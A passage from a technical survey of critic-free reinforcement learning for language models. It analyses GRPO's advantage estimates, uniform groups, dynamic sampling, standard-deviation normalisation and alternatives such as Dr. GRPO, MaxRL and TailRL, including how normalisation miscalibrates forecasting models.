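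However, the criterion is too strict to be very informative about training. Plain centring already fails it at step 1, since with eight responses the expected advantage is $0.875\,\epsilon_i$. The leave-one-out advantage meets the criterion, but the two advantages produce the same training run after a change of learning rate. Hu and colleagues' own remedy also fails. They divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch and call the result effectively unbiased. But as the batch grows, that standard deviation converges to a constant $\sigma$, so the advantage tends to $\epsilon_i/\sigma$, which equals $\epsilon_i$ only if $\sigma$ is 1.

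A more useful criterion would ignore constant factors. GRPO still fails that one, because the factor depends on $\epsilon_i$, and exceptional responses receive less than their proportional share. With graded rewards this can turn the gradient. With rewards of 0 and 1 it can't, because a straight line passes through any two points. Let $a_1$ be the average advantage of a correct response on some prompt and $a_0$ that of a wrong one. The other responses are independent of response $i$, so its average advantage depends only on its own reward, and we can write it as $a_0 + (a_1 - a_0)\,r_i$. The expected gradient is then

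$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\hat A_i\, s_i] &= a_0\, \mathbb{E}[s_i] + (a_1 - a_0)\, \mathbb{E}[r_i s_i] \\
&= (a_1 - a_0)\, \nabla_\theta\, p
\end{aligned}$$

The first term vanishes because score vectors average to zero. The expected gradient therefore points in the direction that increases the success rate, provided that correct responses get a higher advantage than wrong ones. (This leaves out clipping and GRPO's division by response length.)

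Each critic-free method thus gives every prompt a multiplier $a_1 - a_0$. This multiplier is the same for all prompts with leave-one-out baselines or plain centring, but varies with the prompt's success rate under group normalisation. That variation changes the objective when the policy trains on many prompts at once.

### The group mean in mixed groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, studied plain centring, without the standard deviation. They considered only mixed groups, on the grounds that uniform groups produce no update. Their Theorem 1 concerns the average difference between the centred reward $\hat A$ and the true advantage $A$ in these groups:

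$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A - A \mid \text{mixed}] \;\begin{cases} < 0 & \text{if } p < 1/2 \\ = 0 & \text{if } p = 1/2 \\ > 0 & \text{if } p > 1/2 \end{cases}$$

The error comes entirely from the group mean $\hat p$, whose average over all groups is $p$. All-wrong groups have a mean of 0, so leaving them out removes nothing from the total. All-correct groups have a mean of 1 and probability $p^G$, so leaving them out removes $p^G$. Dividing what remains by the probability of a mixed group gives

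$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

For a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, the chance that all eight responses are wrong is $0.9^8 = 0.430$, and the chance that all eight are correct is negligible, so 57.0% of groups are mixed. The average group mean among mixed groups is $0.1/0.570 = 0.176$, which is 0.076, or 76%, too high. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.9, the average is 0.824, which is 0.076 too low.

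If $p$ is below $1/G$, the mean is too high in every mixed group, because a mixed group has at least one correct response and its mean is therefore at least $1/G$. For a group of eight, that minimum is 0.125. At any fixed success rate, the error shrinks quickly as the group gets larger. With 64 responses, the average for the same hard prompt is 0.1001.

Yang and colleagues conclude that correct responses to hard prompts receive too little credit and wrong responses to easy prompts too small a penalty. Their formula gives an average centred reward of 0.7875 for a correct response on our hard prompt, compared with a true advantage of 0.9. But $0.7875 = \frac{7}{8} \times 0.9$, so the shortfall comes from the harmless constant factor introduced by including the response's own reward in the baseline. It disappears with a leave-one-out baseline. The table breaks down the leave-one-out advantages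 on this prompt.

| Response | Chance that its group is mixed | Average advantage in mixed groups | Average over all groups | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | almost 100% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 52.2% | −0.192 | −0.100 | −0.1 |

On a hard prompt, a correct response almost always shares its group with a wrong one, so considering only mixed groups barely changes its average advantage. For wrong responses, however, the average penalty in mixed groups is nearly twice the true value. The other 47.8% of wrong responses are in all-wrong groups and have an advantage of zero, so the average penalty over all wrong responses is exactly the true value.

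### Why uniform groups matter for the average

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group mean is unbiased over all sampled groups, and that their theorem concerns only the mixed ones. Whether the bias affects training therefore depends on what the training program does with uniform groups. Normally they stay in the batch and add zero to the sum. For the leave-one-out gradient $\hat g$ we then have

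$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta\, p = \mathbb{E}[\hat g] &= P(\text{mixed})\; \mathbb{E}[\hat g \mid \text{mixed}] + P(\text{uniform}) \cdot 0 \\
\text{so}\quad \mathbb{E}[\hat g \mid \text{mixed}] &= \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}
\end{aligned}$$

On the hard prompt, the average gradient from a mixed group is 1.76 times too long, but only 57.0% of groups are mixed. The rest contribute nothing, so the average over all groups has the right length (1.76 × 0.570 ≈ 1). Replacing the group mean with the true success rate in mixed groups, while uniform groups still contributed nothing, would introduce an error. Wrong responses would get an advantage of −0.1 in mixed groups and 0 in uniform groups, which averages to −0.052 instead of −0.1.

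A group whose responses all receive the same reward still affects the policy if the loss includes a drift penalty, because the penalty applies regardless of the rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems. For each problem, all 512 responses from a small Qwen model had the same reward. The reward signal vanished and the penalty dominated the updates, which mainly kept the policy close to the reference model.

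### How common are uniform groups?

Bay and Yearick estimated the frequency of uniform groups on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates measured from 64 responses each by Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging $p^G + (1-p)^G$ over the problems gave these shares:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded responses gave 43%, so the formula is accurate here. On 11.2% of the problems, all 64 responses had the same reward, and Bay and Yearick describe these as uniform at any group size. That is probably too pessimistic, because a problem with a 1% success rate yields 64 wrong responses 53% of the time, and a larger sample would eventually include a correct one.

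The share of uniform groups in training runs is similar or higher. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight in which 58.8% of 16,882 recorded steps produced uniform groups. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training, as expected if the policy masters more prompts over time. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports two runs on grade-school problems with batches of 256 responses. Between the first and last steps, the share of responses in uniform groups rose from 28% to 44% in one run but fell from 56% to 34% in the other. Each of these figures comes from a single batch, so much of the change may be chance.

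Even the prompts that lose the most groups can keep some. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 901 prompts through five training runs with groups of eight. Prompts that earlier work had labelled unlearnable produced uniform groups in 68.2% of their appearances, compared with 53.2% for learnable prompts and 21.3% for easy ones. Yet all 156 "unlearnable" prompts produced at least one mixed group. Of these, 35 produced at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable prompt but still improved slowly, so a lack of mixed groups can't fully explain why the policy fails to learn "unlearnable" prompts.

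### Dynamic sampling

Uniform groups don't bias the gradient estimate, but they make it noisier because fewer groups contribute to each step. For this reason, *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups and generates more until the batch is full of mixed ones.

This removes the zeros that balanced the average. Each group that survives on a prompt with success rate $p$ now has an expected gradient that is too long by a factor of

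$$\frac{1}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

For groups of eight, the factor is 1.01 at $p = 0.5$, 1.76 at $p = 0.1$ and 12.9 at $p = 0.01$. Whether this shifts training towards hard and easy prompts depends on how the program replaces discarded groups.

If the algorithm resamples each prompt until a mixed group appears, every prompt gets one mixed group, and the factor multiplies the prompt's weight in full. Bay and Yearick simulated this version with 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy. It solved the hardest quarter of the prompts faster than ordinary GRPO but generated 3.5 times as many samples. Some of that speed presumably came from the extra weight on hard prompts.

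DAPO itself draws new prompts, according to the description in *Reinforce-Ada* (2025). A hard prompt then gets a longer gradient when its group survives, but its group survives less often. Let $q_x$ be the probability of drawing prompt $x$, $P_x$ the probability that its group is mixed, and $\bar P$ the average of $P_x$ over all draws. The expected gradient for one place in the batch is

$$\sum_x \underbrace{\frac{q_x P_x}{\bar P}}_{\text{chance of filling the place}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_x}{P_x}}_{\text{gradient if it does}} = \frac{1}{\bar P} \sum_x q_x\, \nabla_\theta\, p_x$$

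$P_x$ cancels, leaving one factor that is the same for every prompt. If 44% of groups were uniform, as in Big-Math, this factor would be about 1.8, which amounts to a higher learning rate. The filter therefore doesn't change the balance between prompts. This also holds for GRPO's normalised advantages, since they are also zero in uniform groups.

The cancellation is relevant to an objection in *Reinforce-Ada* that dynamic sampling biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty, because groups from other prompts rarely survive the filtering. Most surviving groups do come from medium-difficulty prompts, but the few from very hard or easy prompts count for correspondingly more. *Reinforce-Ada* also makes the fairer complaint that DAPO gives hard prompts no additional responses, so the policy seldom produces a correct one to learn from.

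Dynamic sampling increases the total weight on correct and wrong responses by the same factor, because the advantages in every group add up to zero. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that, on hard prompts, dynamic sampling greatly increases the average penalty for wrong responses while barely changing the average credit for correct ones. It concludes that the policy learns to avoid the observed errors instead of strengthening the rare successes. At $p = 0.1$ with groups of eight, the average penalty grows by a factor of 1.92, but the surviving groups also contain more correct responses (17.6% instead of 10%) and fewer wrong ones (82.4% instead of 90%). The total weight on correct responses therefore grows by a factor of 1.76, and the total on wrong ones by $1.92 \times 0.824/0.9$, which is also 1.76.

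The experimental evidence on dynamic sampling is mixed. *DAPO* reports that training with it reached the same performance faster, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* reports that it contributed more to DAPO's improvement over GRPO than any of the other three changes. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that it hindered further improvement after about step 75. That paper suggests the filter may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only the inferior ones, but this can't be the cause because the filter keeps or discards whole groups.

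Dynamic sampling also requires generating more samples. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a Chinese school-mathematics model, reports three to nine times as many samples generated per batch. Uniform groups alone would not usually explain an increase that large, since even if they made up 59% of the total, only about 2.4 groups would be generated for each one kept. Part of the waste was mixed groups left over once the batch was full, which the developers started saving for the next batch. *DAPO* argues, however, that the longest responses often determine how long generation takes, in which case additional shorter ones add little time.

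### A correction for the bias in mixed groups

Yang and colleagues proposed to correct advantages with a method called history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting, or HA-DW. It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the policy's accuracy over past batches and calls a prompt hard if its group mean is below $C$ and easy if it is above. It then multiplies each advantage by

$$\Phi = \lambda\, \exp\!\big(\pm\,|\hat p - C|\big)$$

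The sign is positive for correct responses to hard prompts and wrong responses to easy prompts, and negative for the rest. The constant $\lambda$ is the same for all prompts, and a value of 1.3 worked best.

If $C$ is 0.5 and one of eight responses is correct, the factor is 1.89 for the correct response and 0.89 for each wrong one. This changes the centred rewards from 0.875 and −0.125 to 1.66 and −0.11, so the weights in the group no longer add up to zero.

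In experiments with groups of eight, HA-DW improved the average score over five mathematics benchmarks for all three models and all three training methods. (GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of the whole response instead of each token's.)

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 → 48.7 | 47.1 → 49.2 | 46.8 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 → 52.5 | 50.2 → 51.7 | 50.7 → 53.4 |
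| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 → 27.1 | 24.9 → 25.8 | 26.5 → 28.1 |

HA-DW's gain over GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model doesn't appear to be due to chance. Over five runs of each method, it improved individual benchmarks by 1.4 to 3.2 points, and the standard deviations across runs were about 0.2 to 0.6. HA-DW also leads to somewhat longer responses, but it still scored 48.0 to GRPO's 46.5 when both methods were limited to generating 120 million tokens in total. The lead shrank to 0.6 points when Yang and colleagues flipped the rewards of some hard prompts, which is a concern for any method that relies more heavily on rare successes.

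It is much less clear that HA-DW works by removing a bias. The listed settings turn off group filtering for every run, including those labelled DAPO. If uniform groups stayed in the batch, the centred gradient had no bias of this kind for HA-DW to remove.

Doubling the group size also tests whether error in the group mean is holding GRPO back. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.1, the average group mean in mixed groups is too high by 0.076 with 8 responses and by 0.023 with 16. If this error were the main problem, larger groups should have recovered much of HA-DW's gain, but the average score rose only half a point, to 47.0, well short of HA-DW's 48.7.

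The theorem describes what happens on average at a known success rate, but during training only the group mean is known. A group with one correct response in eight may come from a prompt with a success rate of 0.05, where 0.125 is too high, or from one with a success rate of 0.3, where it is too low. Yang and colleagues took 50 prompts with one correct response in eight from each of two datasets and sampled 128 responses per prompt to estimate the success rate. It was below 0.125 for 24 prompts from one dataset and 15 from the other, so the group mean was not too high for at least half of the prompts in each.

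The gains seem more likely to come from a change in how much weight each prompt gets. $C$ comes from earlier batches, so the argument about two reward values also applies to HA-DW, and HA-DW's expected gradient on each prompt still points towards a higher success rate. With $C = 0.5$, groups of eight and plain centring, HA-DW multiplies the length of that gradient by $1.01\lambda$ at a success rate of 0.5 and by $1.29\lambda$ at both 0.1 and 0.9, so in this case it shifts training from prompts of medium difficulty towards both hard and easy ones.

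## What does dividing by the group's standard deviation change?

When rewards are 0 or 1, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the expected direction of the update on each prompt. It does give hard and easy prompts more weight than prompts of medium difficulty, and researchers disagree about whether this helps. With graded rewards, the division can also change the direction, and in forecasting tasks it makes models badly overconfident.

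### The update on one prompt

Suppose that $k$ of the $G$ responses to a prompt are correct, with at least one correct and one wrong. Let $\hat p = k/G$, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the mean score vectors of the correct and the wrong responses. GRPO's update on this prompt is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat A_i\, s_i &= \hat p \cdot \frac{1-\hat p}{\sigma}\; \bar s_+ \;-\; (1-\hat p)\cdot\frac{\hat p}{\sigma}\; \bar s_- \\
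&= \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)
\end{aligned}$$

The last step uses $\hat p(1-\hat p) = \sigma^2$. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Plain centring leaves out the division, so its update is $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. For any group, both updates point from the wrong responses towards the correct ones and differ only in length.

Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the size of the update. That is exact for a one-parameter policy, where $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ always equals 1. In general, the length of this difference also varies between prompts. The average score vector of a correct response is $\nabla_\theta\, p / p$, and that of a wrong response is $-\nabla_\theta\, p/(1-p)$, so in a large group

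$$\bar s_+ - \bar s_- \;\approx\; \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p} + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p(1-p)}$$

### The objective behind the update

Multiplying this difference by the variance or by the standard deviation shows what each method maximises:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{plain centring:}\quad & p(1-p)\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p(1-p)} = \nabla_\theta\, p \\
\text{GRPO:}\quad & \sqrt{p(1-p)}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, \big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)
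\end{aligned}$$

Plain centring therefore increases the average success rate over all prompts, while GRPO increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% increases GRPO's average 1.9 times as much as raising it from 50% to 55%.

Statisticians have long used the arcsine function to make the variance of an observed success rate nearly independent of the true rate. After the transformation, the variance is about $1/G$ at any true rate that is not too close to 0 or 1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out the connection to GRPO's objective, but nothing in the original description of GRPO suggests that its designers chose the objective for this reason.

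On a single prompt, the gradients of both objectives point in the same direction, so the weights matter only when training adds up the gradients of many prompts. An update that helps a hard prompt but hurts a medium one may improve one objective and worsen the other. The table lists the weight by which each method multiplies $\nabla_\theta\, p$ in large groups. The last row shows MaxRL, which divides by the group mean.

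| Divide centred rewards by | Weight | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain centring, RLOO) | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Mean (MaxRL) | $1/p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

Only the ratios within a row matter. GRPO gives the hard and the easy prompt 1.67 times the weight of the medium one.

Extreme prompts don't necessarily dominate GRPO's updates despite their larger weights, because the gradient $\nabla_\theta\, p$ is usually small when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. In a one-parameter policy it equals $p(1-p)$, so after dividing by the standard deviation it is 0.3 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.5 at $p = 0.5$. Bay and Yearick applied this calculation to the recorded success rates in Big-Math. Problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total gradient with plain centring and 24.7% with GRPO.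 The share from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

### Small groups weaken the effect

These figures assume very large groups. In a small group, the standard deviation is on average smaller than $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, partly because some groups are uniform and have a standard deviation of zero. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's expected gradient is shorter than in the large-group limit by a factor of about

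$$1 - \frac{1}{8\,G\,p(1-p)}$$

The approximation is poor for small groups at extreme success rates. For $p = 0.05$ and groups of eight, it gives a factor of 0.67, but the exact value is 0.54. The next table lists the exact group size at which the gradient reaches a given share of its large-group length.

| Success rate | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 | 14 | 61 |
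| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 | 69 | 273 |

Bay and Yearick conclude that a single group size gives too many samples to medium prompts and too few to extreme ones, but this is a shortfall only if the developer wants the arcsine objective. For groups of eight, the exact weights at success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 2.3, 1.9 and 2.3, so extreme prompts get only 1.25 times the weight of the medium one. Even on the hardest prompts, the weight can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65, which is the advantage of a single correct response among eight. Small groups bring GRPO closer to plain centring, so changing the group size changes GRPO's objective as well as its noise. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run with groups of eight, extreme prompts contributed 17.0% of the gradient under GRPO and 14.3% under plain centring.

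### The case for dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a question-level difficulty bias. They argue that the update shouldn't divide by the standard deviation, because the policy gradient of the expected reward doesn't contain it. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

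Dr. GRPO also replaces GRPO's division by response length with division by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. Dividing by length gives short correct responses a stronger push per token than long ones. It also gives long wrong responses a weaker penalty per token than short ones, so the policy can reduce its penalty by making wrong responses longer. Unlike division by the standard deviation, division by length changes the direction of the update even on a single prompt with 0/1 rewards, because a response's weight depends on its length as well as on whether it is correct.

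Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where all sequences have the same length and the division is harmless. They also argue that the division may explain part of the growth in response length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which many researchers had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

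One experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH dataset and evaluating it on five mathematics benchmarks. Under both methods, responses grew longer as rewards rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after rewards levelled off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was similar. The same difference in length appeared with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received additional mathematical pretraining.

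These experiments support removing the length division but provide little evidence about the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO changed both at once and the clearest effect was on length. In the best-known result, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight GPUs solved 43.3% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, up from 16.7% before training. That was a record for a model of its size, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the standard deviation, because it reflects the whole training recipe and includes no comparison with GRPO.

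*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* changed the two divisions one at a time on a model with 1 billion parameters. After 80 steps on grade-school problems, standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds. This lead is no larger than the difference between the seeds. The paper concludes that the choice of normalisation doesn't matter much at this scale, although 80 steps may be too few for differences to appear.

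### The division as an adaptive step size

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division on the grounds that it gives each prompt a suitable step size. Curvature measures how quickly a gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a long step can overshoot, so a standard rule sets the step size to the inverse of the curvature. For a simplified policy with fixed features, Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of the success rate is at most

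$$\|\nabla^2_\theta\, p\| \;\le\; 4X^2\, p(1-p)$$

where $X$ is a constant that depends on the features. This limit holds at a single point. A training step covers a small region, and across that region they can only guarantee a limit proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the gradient by the standard deviation therefore matches the step to the guaranteed curvature. Prompts whose responses are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong get longer steps because they can tolerate them.

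If prompts don't interfere with each other, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the algorithm's convergence bound by 5/2 times the average standard deviation over prompts and steps. A smaller bound is a better guarantee, so GRPO improves on the same algorithm without the division when that average is below 0.4. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the factor fell below 1 early on and ended at 0.47.

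The theory has two weaknesses. It compares worst-case guarantees, and a method with a better guarantee isn't necessarily faster. It also uses an upper bound on curvature as an estimate of the curvature. In the one-parameter policy, the second derivative of the success rate is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is 0.072 at $p = 0.1$ but zero at $p = 0.5$, where the variance is highest. The actual curvature would therefore justify a longer step on the medium prompt, but GRPO takes a shorter one. In real training runs, Ge and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.41 between the reward variance and a proxy for curvature.

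The experiments are stronger evidence for the division. Ge and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the grade-school problems of GSM8K with groups of eight, and compared GRPO with plain centring:

- For the first 100 steps, the two performed equally well. Many groups were uniform, and the remaining prompts had similar success rates, so the division scaled them all by about the same factor.
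- Between steps 100 and 300, success rates spread out, and GRPO's lead in training accuracy grew to about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones.
- From step 300 to step 500, the lead narrowed but did not disappear.

All methods used AdamW, an optimiser that largely cancels any rescaling common to all the gradients, so longer steps overall probably don't explain GRPO's lead. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO also did better on a harder training set, though this was tested with one seed. On a training set the model had already largely solved, the methods were indistinguishable over three seeds. The theory predicts no advantage in that case, since few prompts still produce a gradient and those that do are similar.

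Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, a variant that samples prompts with probability proportional to their standard deviation. Prompts with a small standard deviation are drawn less often, which cancels the effect of dividing by it, so the expected update again increases the plain success rate. IS-GRPO slightly outperformed the other methods on the largely solved set because it no longer drew solved prompts. This suggests that developers can gain efficiency without giving up the original objective.

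### Is one objective better than another?

Calling the division a bias, as the argument for Dr. GRPO does, assumes that the average success rate is the right thing to maximise. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, treat it as one option among many. They prove that, with 0/1 rewards, many weighting rules amount to maximising the average of some function $h(p)$ of the success rate $p$, and they derive that function exactly for any group size. For plain REINFORCE, $h(p) = p$. For a method that trains only on correct responses and averages over them, $h(p)$ is close to $\log p$. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives approximately the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Increasing the small constant that implementations add to GRPO's denominator moves the objective towards plain $p$.

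If a policy can solve every prompt, all these objectives have the same optimum as long as $h$ increases with $p$. Davis and Recht therefore compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to the older debate over two standard classification losses, where the best choice varies by task. They see no reason to prefer any other function to $p$ itself, but they admit that the practical effects are hard to predict when there are many prompts.

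Their point about the shared optimum has limited relevance to real training, which usually stops long before the policy solves everything. It also fails if the loss includes a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed GRPO with this penalty, whose strength is $\beta$. If each round of training reaches its optimum, then the success rate $p_n$ after round $n$ satisfies

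$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's success rate and $\varepsilon$ is the small constant in the denominator. With plain centring, the last term would be $1/\beta$. The division thus weakens the penalty relative to the reward, most of all on very hard and very easy prompts. As an illustration, take a strong penalty with $\beta = 1$ and a reference success rate of 10%. Plain centring then settles at a success rate of 23%, and GRPO at 45%. A developer who removes the division but keeps the old penalty coefficient has therefore also made the penalty stronger.

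### Dividing by the mean instead

If the aim is to help with hard prompts, GRPO's weights have an obvious drawback, since they favour nearly solved prompts just as much. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which divides the centred rewards by the group's mean and skips groups with no correct response:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{MaxRL}} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\mu}$$

Prompt A from the earlier example has two correct responses out of eight. Each correct response gets an advantage of 3 and each wrong one gets −1. Prompt B has seven correct responses out of eight, and the advantages are 0.14 and −1. The total upward weight on A is six times that on B, compared with 1.71 times under plain centring and 1.31 times under GRPO.

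In large groups, MaxRL maximises $\log p$, the same quantity that ordinary supervised training would maximise if it could calculate the probability of a correct answer directly. The paper expands its gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

where pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. Plain reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. A group of $G$ responses lets MaxRL include the first $G-1$ terms, so larger groups improve the objective itself as well as reducing noise. With groups of eight, the weight at a success rate of 0.1 is 5.2 instead of 10.

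The experiments range from small controlled tests to language models:

- **Mazes.** A small network with 3 million parameters trained on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 responses per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.
- **Repeated training on GSM8K.** A 360-million-parameter model went over the same problems up to 50 times. GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes, while MaxRL learned more slowly, overtook them at about 30 passes and kept improving. Pass@$k$ fell sharply with GRPO and RLOO but much less with MaxRL.
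- **Competition mathematics.** Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained for 1,000 steps with 16 responses per prompt. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy with a single response. In seven of eight comparisons, it also improved pass@$k$ over both the GRPO model and the untrained model. With a perfect check to pick out correct answers, it needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO.

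The paper suggests that GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts may contribute to its loss of pass@$k$. This can't be the whole explanation, because RLOO also lost pass@$k$ on GSM8K without that extra weight. A lack of emphasis on hard prompts would fit both cases better.

A milder change is to multiply GRPO's advantages by $1-\hat p$. In large groups, prompts with success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 then have weights of 3, 1 and 0.33. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this is effectively equivalent to sampling hard prompts more often, as Kimi 1.5's developers did.

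Emphasising hard prompts can amplify noise. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, considers all weights of the form $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 0$ is plain reinforcement learning and $\gamma = 1$ is MaxRL. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to groups with only one or two correct responses, whose average direction is the noisiest. Zheng concludes that the best $\gamma$ depends on the evaluation metric, the noise and how strongly each prompt responds to training, so MaxRL's value of 1 isn't always best. The argument is mathematical and assumes prompts don't interfere with each other.

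MaxRL requires 0/1 rewards. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to graded rewards between 0 and 1 by treating every possible threshold as a separate pass mark. Their method, TailRL, maximises the average log-probability of exceeding a random threshold. For each threshold, the responses that exceed it share one unit of credit equally. If four responses earn 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, they share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, which is 0.05 each. The best response alone receives the remaining 0.8, for a total of 0.85. It therefore gets 17 times the credit of the others, although its reward is only five times as high. (TailRL then centres these values.)

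On a code-optimisation task, the best of 1,024 programs from the TailRL model ran 7.7 times as fast as the original, while models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the input. On a task of locating items on a computer screen, TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1,024 with at least 128 times fewer samples.

### When the division makes a model overconfident

So far, the division has only changed the balance between prompts, because each response earned a fixed reward of 0 or 1. In forecasting, the same response can earn different rewards depending on the outcome. Suppose an event occurs 80% of the time and the policy always predicts either 80% or 99%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the policy assigned to the actual outcome, so predicting the true probability, 80%, earns the most on average.

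| Prediction | Reward if the event occurs | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.93 |

The training program scores every prediction in a group against the same recorded outcome. If the event occurred, a 99% prediction gets a reward 0.21 higher than an 80% prediction. If it didn't, the reward is 3.00 lower. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes these two gaps the same size, for any given mix of predictions in the group. The 99% prediction scores higher in four groups out of five and lower by the same amount in the fifth, so GRPO trains the policy to predict 99%. Subtracting the group mean without dividing preserves the original gaps, and the policy learns to predict 80%.

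Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, discovered this effect and tested it in two settings. The first was a simulation with 20 kinds of event and 99 possible predictions, from 1% to 99%. The policy trained with GRPO learned to predict 1% for every event with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every event with one above 50%. In the second setting, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. Its rewards were based on the results of CRISPR gene-editing experiments. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies.

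| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Removing the division by the group's standard deviation fixed the problem, so the division was the cause. Changing the amount of clipping in the simulation made almost no difference. Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because it depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 50%.

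*AlphaBet* (2026) reports the same effect in a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, trained to forecast events. It compares training with and without the division under two reward rules, one logarithmic and one based on squared error. Under both, the division made the model's probabilities progressively worse and too extreme, but accuracy did not differ significantly.

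## Is it better to normalise over the whole batch?

REINFORCE++ divides advantages by one standard deviation for the whole batch, while GRPO uses a separate one for each prompt. If each group's mean is subtracted first, dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps the same balance between prompts as subtracting the mean alone. This method did better than GRPO's normalisation in some experiments and showed no difference in others. Few of these experiments repeated their training runs, so most of the reported gaps could be chance.

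### The two versions of REINFORCE++

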